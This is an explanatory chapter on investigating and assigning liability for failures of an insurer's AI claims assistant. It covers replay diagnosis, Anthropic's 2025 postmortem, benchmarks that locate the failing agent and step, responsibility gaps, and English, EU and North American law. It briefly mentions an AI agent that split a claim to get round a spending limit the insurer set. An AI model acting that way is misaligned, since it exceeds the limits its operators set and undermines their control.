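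Delay can do far more harm in medicine. Almarie and colleagues found that the FDA took a median of 162 days to clear an AI device in 2024. With a plan approved in advance, a manufacturer could avoid that wait for each change the plan covers. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers in the EU to sell models that never change, even though patients and clinical practice do. The harm from an outdated model is also easy to overlook. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after release, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because it isn't a reportable event. Managers can expect blame for a bad update but rarely for releasing a good one six months late, so organisations will probably tend to move too slowly.

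### When rollback is impossible

Restoring the old version stops new errors, but it doesn't recover money already paid or letters already sent. The insurer has to find the affected claims in its records and correct them one by one.

Sometimes the old version no longer works properly after a rollback. The new one may have saved claims in a format that the old one can't read, or engineers may have retrained the fraud classifier on the new version's mistakes. The supplier may also have retired the old model. If customers stopped describing the damage in words because the new version asked for photographs, a text-only version would do worse than it did before. And if fraudsters learned the €500 limit from the new version's letters, they will still know it after the rollback.

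Engineers can prevent some of this by writing data in the old format until the waiting period ends and by rehearsing the rollback before the canary release starts. They should also check that a rollback has worked. InfoQ reports that after Anthropic said it had removed the harmful instruction from Claude Code, one user still found instructions to be brief.

The old version can also stay in service. Fibresolve's new version needs a lung-function measurement that some patients don't have, so the company kept the old one for them. The old version handled 29 of the 300 test patients. If the insurer has no usable old version, it has to send the affected claims to its claims handlers until a repaired version passes the tests.

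## Tracing a failure to its cause

Restoring an old version may stop a failure before anyone knows its cause. The insurer still has to find the cause, because otherwise the next update may bring the fault back and nobody will know which other customers it harmed.

Suppose the assistant wrongly rejects a claim for a stolen bicycle. In the week before, the supplier updated the model, an engineer shortened the instructions, and a colleague uploaded new policy wording. Any of these changes could have caused the error, but none of them may have, because the assistant also made some mistakes before that week.

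### From one complaint to a comparison of rates

The insurer should preserve the evidence before an engineer repairs the fault, because the repair may destroy the only version of the system that still shows it. It should suspend automatic deletion for the affected claims, copy the system as it stood on the day of the failure, and ask the supplier to keep its logs, which may otherwise be deleted within weeks.

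Next, the insurer compares the rate of wrong rejections before and after the week of changes, which requires counting correct decisions as well as wrong ones. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a safety test for AI agents. Responses from services, as opposed to local files, delivered 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the tasks in the test used that route, so the first figure alone doesn't show that services are more vulnerable.

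The engineer then replays the bicycle claim 50 times on the saved copy, and 50 more times with each component in turn restored to its earlier version.

| Set-up | Wrong rejections in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| As on the day | 20 |
| Old model | 18 |
| Old instructions | 4 |
| Old policy wording | 21 |
| All three old | 3 |

Restoring the old instructions cuts the rejections from 20 to 4, a gap that would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Restoring the old model or the old policy wording makes no clear difference. As a check, the engineer should put the new instructions into an otherwise old system. If the assistant then rejects the claim in about 20 runs out of 50, the new instructions were enough to cause the fault on their own. If it rejects the claim in only three or four, they caused the fault only in combination with another change.

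Replaying each set-up only once would have been nearly worthless, because a single success may have nothing to do with the change, as with the failed group orders that succeeded on a rerun. At a 40% failure rate, the claim succeeds on a single replay 60% of the time, so an engineer who restored the old model and tried once would probably have seen a success and blamed the supplier. Ten successes in a row after a change that fixed nothing would happen only about 0.6% of the time. If the claim fails in only 5% of runs, the engineer needs about 60 successes in a row, by the rule of three, before crediting the change.

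Replays can also match one another and still differ from the original event. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points and restored each saved state five times. Tools in this environment failed at random. The five restored copies always matched, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference. The experiment used a fixed script instead of an agent, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change a real model's behaviour.

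The final outcome was the same in every run, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem. The insurer should therefore compare each step of the replays with the original record before swapping components, for example by checking whether the look-up returned the same policy.

### How many failures did the change cause?

If $r_0$ is the failure rate before a change and $r_1$ the rate after it, the share of later failures that are due to the change is

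$$\text{excess fraction} = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

Suppose wrong rejections rise from 2% to 5% of valid claims. Among 10,000 claims the insurer would have expected 200 wrong rejections but gets 500, so the change caused about 300 of them, or 60%. If one of these 500 customers complains, the change is more likely than not the reason for the rejection. If the rate rises only to 3%, the change caused 100 of 300 wrong rejections, or 33%. It is then probably not the reason for any particular rejection, even though it harmed 100 people. The dividing line is a doubling of the failure rate. (Whether a court would accept such a figure is a separate legal question.)

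The calculation assumes the rate would have stayed at 2% without the change. But a storm could have brought in harder claims that week, or reviewers who heard about the update might have looked more carefully and found more errors.

It also assumes that the change prevented no failures. Suppose the old version failed on 2% of claims, and the update fixed half of those failures but introduced new ones in another 2% of claims. The overall rate rises from 2% to 3%, so the excess fraction is still 33%, but the update caused two-thirds of the failures. If the other assumptions hold, the excess fraction is therefore a minimum for the share of failures the update caused. The insurer can look for prevented failures by running the claims that used to fail through the new version.

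The two rates are usually also estimates. If the insurer found 20 failures in 1,000 claims checked before the change and 50 in 1,000 checked after it, the 95% interval for the excess fraction runs from about 33% to 76%. That is too wide to support "more likely than not" with much confidence. With 10,000 claims in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 53% and 66%.

An average over all claims may also be a poor guide to a single claim. The bicycle claim failed in 40% of replays with the new instructions and 8% with the old ones, so its excess fraction is 80%. That figure is better evidence about this customer than the 60% for all claims, if the replays reproduce the conditions on the day.

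### Three faults at once in Claude

In August and September 2025, three unrelated faults made some of Anthropic's Claude models worse at the same time. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail, although outsiders can't check the account. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs, and offers it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

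| Fault | Start | Effect | Models | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug on TPUs | 25 or 26 August | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks from 4 September |

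The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, and it peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached the wrong server would probably reach it again with the next message, and some people therefore had a persistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

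The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit calculations, which could produce different results for which token was most probable. In late August 2025, they deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed.

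But the workaround had been hiding a second problem. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

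### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations didn't detect the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to any one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which seemed routine.

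An average can hide a fault of this kind. In a hypothetical system where 2% of correctly routed requests and 22% of misrouted requests fail, misrouting 0.8% of requests gives an overall failure rate of 2.16%, which few evaluations could distinguish from 2%. Misrouting 16% raises the overall rate to 5.2%. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would show the difference between 22% and 2% from the first day. It would also help explain an individual user's failure. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the routing error would account for only about 7% of all failures, but for 91% of those on the wrong servers. An investigator can tell which figure applies only if someone recorded which server handled the request.

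Privacy rules slowed the work too. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't sent in as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the failures they were trying to reproduce. In response, Anthropic planned better tools for investigating feedback without weakening this protection, which most users would want to keep. It also planned more sensitive evaluations that run continuously on the live systems.

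On 9 September, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 as affected by a bug, apparently the compiler bug. By 17 September, the company was confident only that the compiler bug had affected Haiku 3.5. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back on that model anyway.

Because the bug disappears when someone turns on a debugging tool, it may well have affected Sonnet 4 without showing up in a test. But Sonnet 4 also had the other two faults in late August, and those could account for the complaints on their own. Once Anthropic had fixed all three, later improvements in Sonnet 4 couldn't show which explanation was right.

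### Causes, conditions and decisions

An investigation report should distinguish the technical cause from the conditions that contributed to the failure and from the decisions people made. In the compiler case, the technical cause was an operation that returned the wrong tokens. Batch size was a contributing condition because the bug appeared only at certain sizes. Weak evaluations were another because they let the fault last longer. The decisions included using an approximate method and removing the workaround.

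The technical cause of the bicycle claim failure was the shortened instructions, which led the assistant to skip a clause. A manager had approved the edit without running the regression tests, and a claims handler with too many cases later approved the rejection without reading it. If the report listed only "faulty instructions" as the cause, the insurer would correct one sentence and leave the workload and the approval process unchanged.

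Each possible cause needs different evidence. The engineer can confirm a technical cause by replaying the claim with one component changed. The insurer can check whether workload contributed by comparing how many planted errors handlers catch on busy and quiet days. Whether the manager's decision was reasonable depends on what the manager knew at the time and what the alternatives were, so the investigator needs dated approvals, the test results that were available and an interview with the manager.

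The shares of failures attributed to different causes can also add up to more than 100%. Suppose the rate of wrong rejections stays at 2% with either the new model or the new policy wording alone, but rises to 5% with both. Removing either change would prevent 60% of the wrong rejections, so the supplier and the insurer can each truthfully attribute 60% to the other's change. These percentages can't be used to divide the blame between the two companies, because the extra failures occur only when both changes are present.

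### Finding the responsible agent and step

If several agents handle a claim, the investigator also has to find out which one went wrong, and when. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can do this from the log. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human experts labelled the decisive error and the agent responsible for it. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

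Newer methods mostly reorganise the log before a model judges it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw a graph of which steps used the results of earlier ones, and then traces suspicious steps through it. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one agent builds a similar graph, and another follows it backwards from the failure and checks each link against the original log. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects the steps that fed into the final answer and shortens the rest. The paper also reruns ten older methods under the same conditions. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 longer failures, in which the decisive error typically came 48 steps before the end.

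Researchers usually score the agent and the step separately and count a step as correct only if it matches the label exactly. The table gives the highest step accuracy they report on each set, along with the same method's agent accuracy.

| Test set | Right agent | Right step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 failures | 72% | 53% | Deng and colleagues |
| Its 126 failures from automatically designed teams | 71% | 55% | Bakish and colleagues |
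| Its 58 failures from a hand-built team | 62% | 36% | Luo and colleagues, rerunning an older method |
| LongRCA Bench | 51% | 24% | Zhang, Feng and colleagues |

This is a large improvement in little more than a year, but the scores are not all comparable. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each Who&When task, while Bakish and colleagues didn't. Some test sets are also easier than others. Bakish and colleagues came within three steps of the labelled step in 84% of failures from the automatically designed teams, but those runs average fewer than nine steps, so a guess near the middle would often be as close.

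Planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting a mistake, so they know where each failure began. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports finding the right step in 91% of test cases from this set after training on other cases from it. The figures were only 45% and 33% on the two parts of Who&When, which contains natural errors, after training on different data. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 72% on the planted errors and 11% to 12% on Who&When without special training. A vendor that quotes only the higher figure is probably overstating how well its tool will work on the insurer's failures.

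An attribution method may score well without reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. On several sets of these agents' failures, a rule that always named the last step as the cause was right 67% to 96% of the time and beat every method they tried. Many of the agents had given up, and the labelling convention treated the step where they gave up as the decisive one. The insurer should therefore compare any attribution tool with simple rules such as "always the last step" on its own past failures.

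"Where it went wrong" can mean different things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, which is the earliest deviation that led to the failure. For example, an agent might misread a policy date at step 5, and a second agent assigned to check the date might accept it at step 20. An engineer trying to prevent the misreading needs to find step 5, while a manager investigating why the check failed needs step 20.

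For now, these tools are best at producing a shortlist. On one set of 85 failures, the method of Jin and colleagues ranked the labelled step first 36% of the time and among its top five 78% of the time. To test a suspected step, an engineer corrects it, lets the agents continue from there and compares the success rate with that of uncorrected replays. If a failed run has 150 steps and each test takes 30 replays, testing five candidates takes 150 replays, while testing every step would take 4,500. If the original mistake also changed a database, the engineer has to restore the database too, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, or the corrected agent will continue with the altered data.

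### When the answer is "undetermined"

Some failures have no decisive step, so an investigator who must always name one will sometimes invent it. Naagarajan and Streif checked every point in 596 failed runs to see whether the correct actions could still have achieved the customer's goal. The agent did something that made the goal unreachable in only 66 runs (11%). In most of the others, it failed because it stopped before taking the actions still needed. The share of failures in which the agent made the goal unreachable depends heavily on the task, from 2% for one agent in retail to 87% for another in telephone support.

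The finding should also be "undetermined" if the necessary records are missing, nobody can rebuild the system as it was, or the replays fit two explanations equally well. The insurer should decide at the start how many replays and how much staff time to allow for the case, because an investigator can always think of another test. Two days might be enough for a dispute over one bicycle. If the assistant has sent bank details to strangers, the insurer should keep investigating until no useful tests remain.

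Failing to reproduce an error doesn't show that it was a fluke. If 300 replays all succeed, the failure rate for that claim under those conditions is probably below 1%, but the conditions may have been wrong, as they may have been in Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4. To attribute an error to random variation, the investigator should be able to show that the unchanged system makes this kind of mistake at roughly the expected rate, and that the rate hasn't risen. Without that evidence, the investigator should report the cause as unknown.

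The insurer can see that the policy covers the theft without knowing why the assistant rejected the bicycle claim, so it should pay the customer. It can also roll back a suspected change if doing so would cause little disruption, as Anthropic did on Sonnet 4, but it should record that the rollback was a precaution. Otherwise, people will later cite it as proof that the change caused the failure.

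The written finding should list the explanations the investigator ruled out, those that remain, and the missing fact that would have decided between them. If that fact was the name of the server or the version of a document, the insurer should start recording it that day. The finding should also state what would reopen the case, such as a second rejection of the same kind or a notice from the supplier about a fault on those dates.

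## Deciding who is responsible and who is liable

Someone has to decide who is responsible and who is liable for a failure, even if an investigation doesn't find the cause. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame or owes an explanation, while liability is a legal duty to compensate someone. An insurer can be liable for an error that was nobody's fault, and an engineer can deserve blame for a careless edit that harmed no one.

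### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think AI can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The best-known argument for this view is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004).

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone meets both conditions. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
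3. Nobody writes the rules that a learning machine follows. Its maker can't read them in the trained network, and they may change as the machine keeps learning in use.
4. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict or control what the machine will do in a given case, so it is unfair to hold either of them responsible.

Matthias imagines an elevator that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. Knowing that 97% of elevators perform close to their best doesn't identify who should answer for this delay. Matthias also thinks society won't give up such machines, since simpler ones can't do the same work.

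The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning while in use. The insurer's assistant doesn't, and its behaviour changes mainly when someone changes the model, the instructions or the data. But as with those systems, nobody can read its rules, and nobody at the insurer could have predicted that it would reject a particular customer's claim.

The first premise is weak because it requires foresight that is too specific. A driver who knows the car's brakes are worn doesn't know whom it will hit, but is still to blame for driving it. Similarly, the insurer knew from its tests that the assistant would wrongly reject some valid claims, and used it anyway. People at the insurer also decided to let the assistant reject claims without a claims handler reading them, and chose how many rejections to check each week. They had knowledge and control when they made those decisions, so they can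 be held responsible for them.

Matthias partly anticipates this reply, and allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers. On supervision, the paper describes a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas with no senior pathologist, where requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the machine's purpose. That is fair for the remote clinic, but the insurer has claims handlers and chose to save money by not having them check every rejection.

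### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias describes only one of four gaps. The examples in the table are new.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A supplier's update causes wrong rejections that no reasonable test would have caught |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision | A claims handler can't tell a customer why the assistant rejected the claim |
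| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decision to citizens | A council uses a similar assistant for housing grants, and the contractor won't reveal how it works |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm, and are able to | The engineers think only about how fast the assistant settles claims |

These gaps predate learning machines. Large bureaucracies have long made decisions to which so many people contributed that no one was clearly to blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI makes the problem worse by adding more contributors and a component that is hard to explain.

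Each gap needs its own remedy. Even if the insurer promptly compensates every customer it wrongly rejected, its claims handlers may still be unable to explain the rejections, and its engineers may still think only about speed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against "solutionism", the belief that a new law or a more explainable model would be enough. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the technology and the organisation around it to respond to the relevant human reasons. The aim is sensible, but they only sketch it, so an insurer couldn't use it as a procedure.

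### When everyone took care

A customer could suffer a loss even if the insurer tested the assistant properly, the supplier announced its changes and the claims handlers did their jobs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Simpson and Müller that such a loss need not be a moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though their engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers keep the total risk, and the risk to each person, as low as is technically feasible.

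Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that the argument assumes people agree on what reasonable care means. Engineers know what it means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. The objection is weaker now than in 2021, because few engineers would defend an insurer that changed its assistant's instructions without running regression tests. But there is still no accepted figure for how many wrong rejections are tolerable.

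Even if nobody deserves blame, someone has to bear the loss. Matthias notes that society often shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. An insurer that wrongly rejects a claim still owes the money, whether or not anyone was careless, because it promised to pay valid claims. The question is harder if a delivery robot injures a pedestrian who has no contract with anyone involved. The law can then either leave the loss with the victim or make someone pay without proof of fault. For AI supplied purely as software, English law mostly leaves the loss with the victim, while new EU rules make someone pay without proof of fault for some kinds of harm.

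### Liability under English law

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it. The statement isn't binding, but courts may well consult it because they have decided very few cases about AI harms.

The Statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, this covers systems with an unpredictable relation between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited user control over the output. These features resemble the variability and opacity that the insurer has to measure. But AI isn't a legal person, so the claimant must sue a person or an organisation. The Statement covers only unintended harm and excludes data protection, so it doesn't settle who pays when the assistant sends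 bank details to a stranger.

The drafters expect contracts to settle most disputes within a supply chain. A victim with no relevant contract will usually have to prove negligence, which has four parts.

The defendant must have owed the victim a **duty of care**. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients this duty if it should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe a duty, because people can use the model in so many ways. English negligence law also makes it harder to claim for purely financial loss than for injury, so the insurer's customers will mostly rely on their policies.

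A defendant breaches the duty of care by taking less care than a reasonable person would in the same position. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that a court can't examine the reasoning behind a rule that nobody wrote, so it will probably look at the training data, the tests and the choice of model. The claim may not succeed if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers can also be negligent for *not* using AI where a competent colleague would have.

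**Causation.** The victim usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. This is difficult when the system is opaque, but Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that experts can run experiments to test different scenarios. The replays of the bicycle claim are one such experiment and can support the victim's case without revealing the model's reasoning.

If evidence is missing because the defendant failed to keep records it should have kept, a court may judge the victim's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere traces this principle to Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company. An insurer therefore can't count on an empty log to win a dispute.

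English courts have also relaxed the usual test of causation in two situations. When several careless parties contributed to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient, it may be enough that each contributed materially, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Suppose three companies each make a careless change to a home alarm, and any two of the changes would stop it from working. Each company can truthfully argue that the alarm would have failed without its own change, so the usual test would excuse all of them.

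The other exception comes from Fairchild, a case about asbestos exposure at several workplaces. Scientists couldn't determine which exposure had caused the disease, so the court accepted it as enough that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk. Lawyers could argue that an opaque model makes causation similarly impossible to prove. But courts have not applied this exception outside personal injury cases, so the argument would be ambitious in a dispute about a rejected claim.

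**Foreseeability.** The harm must have been of a foreseeable kind. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the drafters think it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on what the system can do and how closely someone supervised it or should have supervised it. The phrase "of that kind" matters for the agent that split a €1,400 claim, because the insurer could have foreseen that an agent might get round a spending limit, though not how it would do so.

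Mandagere also says the drafters compare AI to a child. When an adult carelessly gives a child the means to cause harm, the child's decision to use it usually doesn't excuse the adult. The comparison suggests that "the AI decided" will be a poor defence, which goes against Matthias's conclusion, at least in law.

An organisation can be liable even if it took care. A hospital can't pass on its duty to treat patients safely, so an NHS trust would be liable for harm from a defective diagnostic tool that it bought, though it could then try to recover some of the money from the developer (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, *New tech old law part 2*, 2026). The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) thinks it excludes AI supplied purely as software. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms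 in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. For now, if no one was at fault and no special rule applies, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" (quoted in Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), which in practice means with the victim.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems and software used over the internet, counts as a product, so an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. The main exception is free, open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity.

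The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. It does not cover damage to property used only for work, or purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. If the insurer wrongly rejects a customer's claim, the customer's loss is financial, so the Directive probably doesn't cover it.

Suppose an insurer sells an alarm that detects burst pipes by sound. The alarm carries the insurer's name, but another company made the AI model inside it. An update stops the alarm from recognising leaks in plastic pipes, and a customer's kitchen floods. The customer can claim against the insurer, which counts as a manufacturer because it put its name on the alarm, and possibly against the model's maker too.

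A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. An alarm is meant to prevent damage, so a court will consider its failure to do so. A warning that the alarm may miss some leaks does not by itself excuse a defect.

**Learning and updates.** If a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Releasing a better version doesn't in itself prove that the old one was defective.

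Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. For the alarm, this evidence could include the dates of updates and the test results for plastic pipes.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 makes this easier. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

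Another presumption covers cases so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. This is the Directive's main way of dealing with opaque systems, because the customer with the flooded kitchen doesn't have to explain how a neural network failed. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and good test records make that much easier.

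Under the state-of-the-art defence, a manufacturer isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, either at the time of sale or while the product remained in its control. The test is objective, so a manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance. The defence would be weak for the alarm, because testing it with recordings of leaking plastic pipes would have revealed the fault. It might be stronger for the first cases of broad misbehaviour after narrow training, which surprised even specialists. The Directive lets member states remove this defence in some circumstances, so the outcome may depend on the country.

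National laws also have to be in place, because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company without them. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that on 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put its bill before parliament. An Austrian whose kitchen floods in January might therefore have to rely on the older rules, at least for a while.

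The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output in some cases, but the Commission has since withdrawn it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are divided over whether to bring such rules back. Without such rules, national law decides most claims for financial loss or discrimination caused by AI.

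### Claims in the United States and Canada

*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) lists four routes to liability in the United States. Besides negligence and product liability, a court might treat an activity as abnormally dangerous, or hold a company liable for an AI agent's actions as it would for an employee's. An article in the magazine Noema argues that, in practice, developers are liable for negligence only if they omitted a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the injury. Victims of a new kind of failure would then have few remedies, because no established precaution would exist.

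In Raine v OpenAI, a California case still undecided in July 2026, the claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to a suicide. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT advised the user more than a hundred times to seek help.

A Canadian tribunal decided a simpler case, in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about bereavement fares. According to robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026), the airline was liable for what its chatbot told customers, just as it was for the rest of its website. Nobody had to establish why the chatbot was wrong. In many disputes over AI, the business that dealt with the customer will probably likewise pay first and then look for someone to share the cost.

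### What the parties can settle beforehand

The insurer and its supplier can agree before release who will bear each kind of loss. A reasonable allocation assigns the loss from each failure to the party best able to prevent it, as in the table below.

| Failure | Who pays | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors within the accepted rate | Insurer | The pre-release tests |
| Errors after a change that the supplier didn't announce | Supplier | Model versions and daily checks |
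| Errors from outdated policy wording | Insurer | The retrieved documents |
| An agent getting round a limit that the insurer set | Insurer | The agent's tool calls |
| A serious error whose cause remains unknown | Half each, up to a limit | Proof that both sides investigated |

The last row is easy to forget, but some investigations will end without identifying a cause. If the contract has no rule for these cases, the party with the burden of proof, usually the insurer, will lose. An equal split also gives both sides a reason to keep good records, because either might pay less if the cause were known.

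Contracts allocate losses mainly through warranties, indemnities and liability caps. A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that the supplier will announce every model change. An indemnity is a promise to cover a specified loss, and a cap limits the total the supplier has to pay. Suppose the supplier caps its liability at one year's fees, or €60,000, and an unannounced change causes 300 wrong rejections that cost the insurer €2,000 each. The insurer loses €600,000 and recovers €60,000.

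A&O Shearman calls companies in this position the "squeezed middle" because they may owe their customers more than they can recover from their suppliers. CMS's *UKJT consultation* advises businesses to align the warranties, indemnities and exclusions along the supply chain. A small insurer may not be able to negotiate a higher cap, in which case it should limit how many claims the assistant can reject before a person looks at them.

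Businesses also use contracts to pass losses on to customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. The new Directive wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover lost money. But a manufacturer can't use a contract to avoid liability under the Directive for injury and property damage, and an agreement between the insurer and its supplier doesn't reduce what either of them owes a victim.

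Parliament can also settle responsibility in advance. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a self-driving car isn't criminally liable for how it drives in self-driving mode. The manufacturer or software developer is liable instead, as the policy organisation interface explains. This works partly because the law can define when the car is driving itself. It would be harder to define when the assistant, rather than the claims handler, is making the decision if the handler approves 200 of its verdicts a day.

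Inside the insurer, each task needs a named person. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to assign four responsibilities for the most serious risks: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The insurer could give oversight to a board member, ownership to the head of claims, monitoring to the risk team and assurance to an internal auditor, who should not report to the head of claims. All of them also need enough time and authority, or naming them will only settle who is blamed for a failure, without making one less likely.

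Insurance can cover losses that the parties couldn't prevent or pass on. The insurer can budget for two random wrong rejections a week, or about 100 a year, so it has little reason to buy cover for them. It has more reason to insure against a single bad update that affects thousands of claims, but that cover is harder for other companies to offer because the same update could affect many of their customers at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Businesses should therefore check whether their existing policies cover AI errors.

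Munich Re has offered specialist cover for the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover for AI failures, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Such a policy might pay if a system's accuracy falls from 95% at the start to 85% later. To claim, the policyholder has to know both figures, so the test results and monitoring data become part of the claim. English law requires a business to tell its insurer about important risks that it knows of or should have found through a reasonable search. A business that chooses not to look for problems could therefore lose its cover.

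### One failure with and without records

Suppose the supplier replaces the assistant's model on 1 March without telling the insurer, and the new model rejects an extra 20 valid claims a week. Under the contract, the supplier pays for such errors up to the €60,000 cap. One customer whose claim is rejected has a storm-damaged roof and can't afford to repair it without the €4,000 that the insurer owes. In April, rain gets in and causes another €6,000 of damage.

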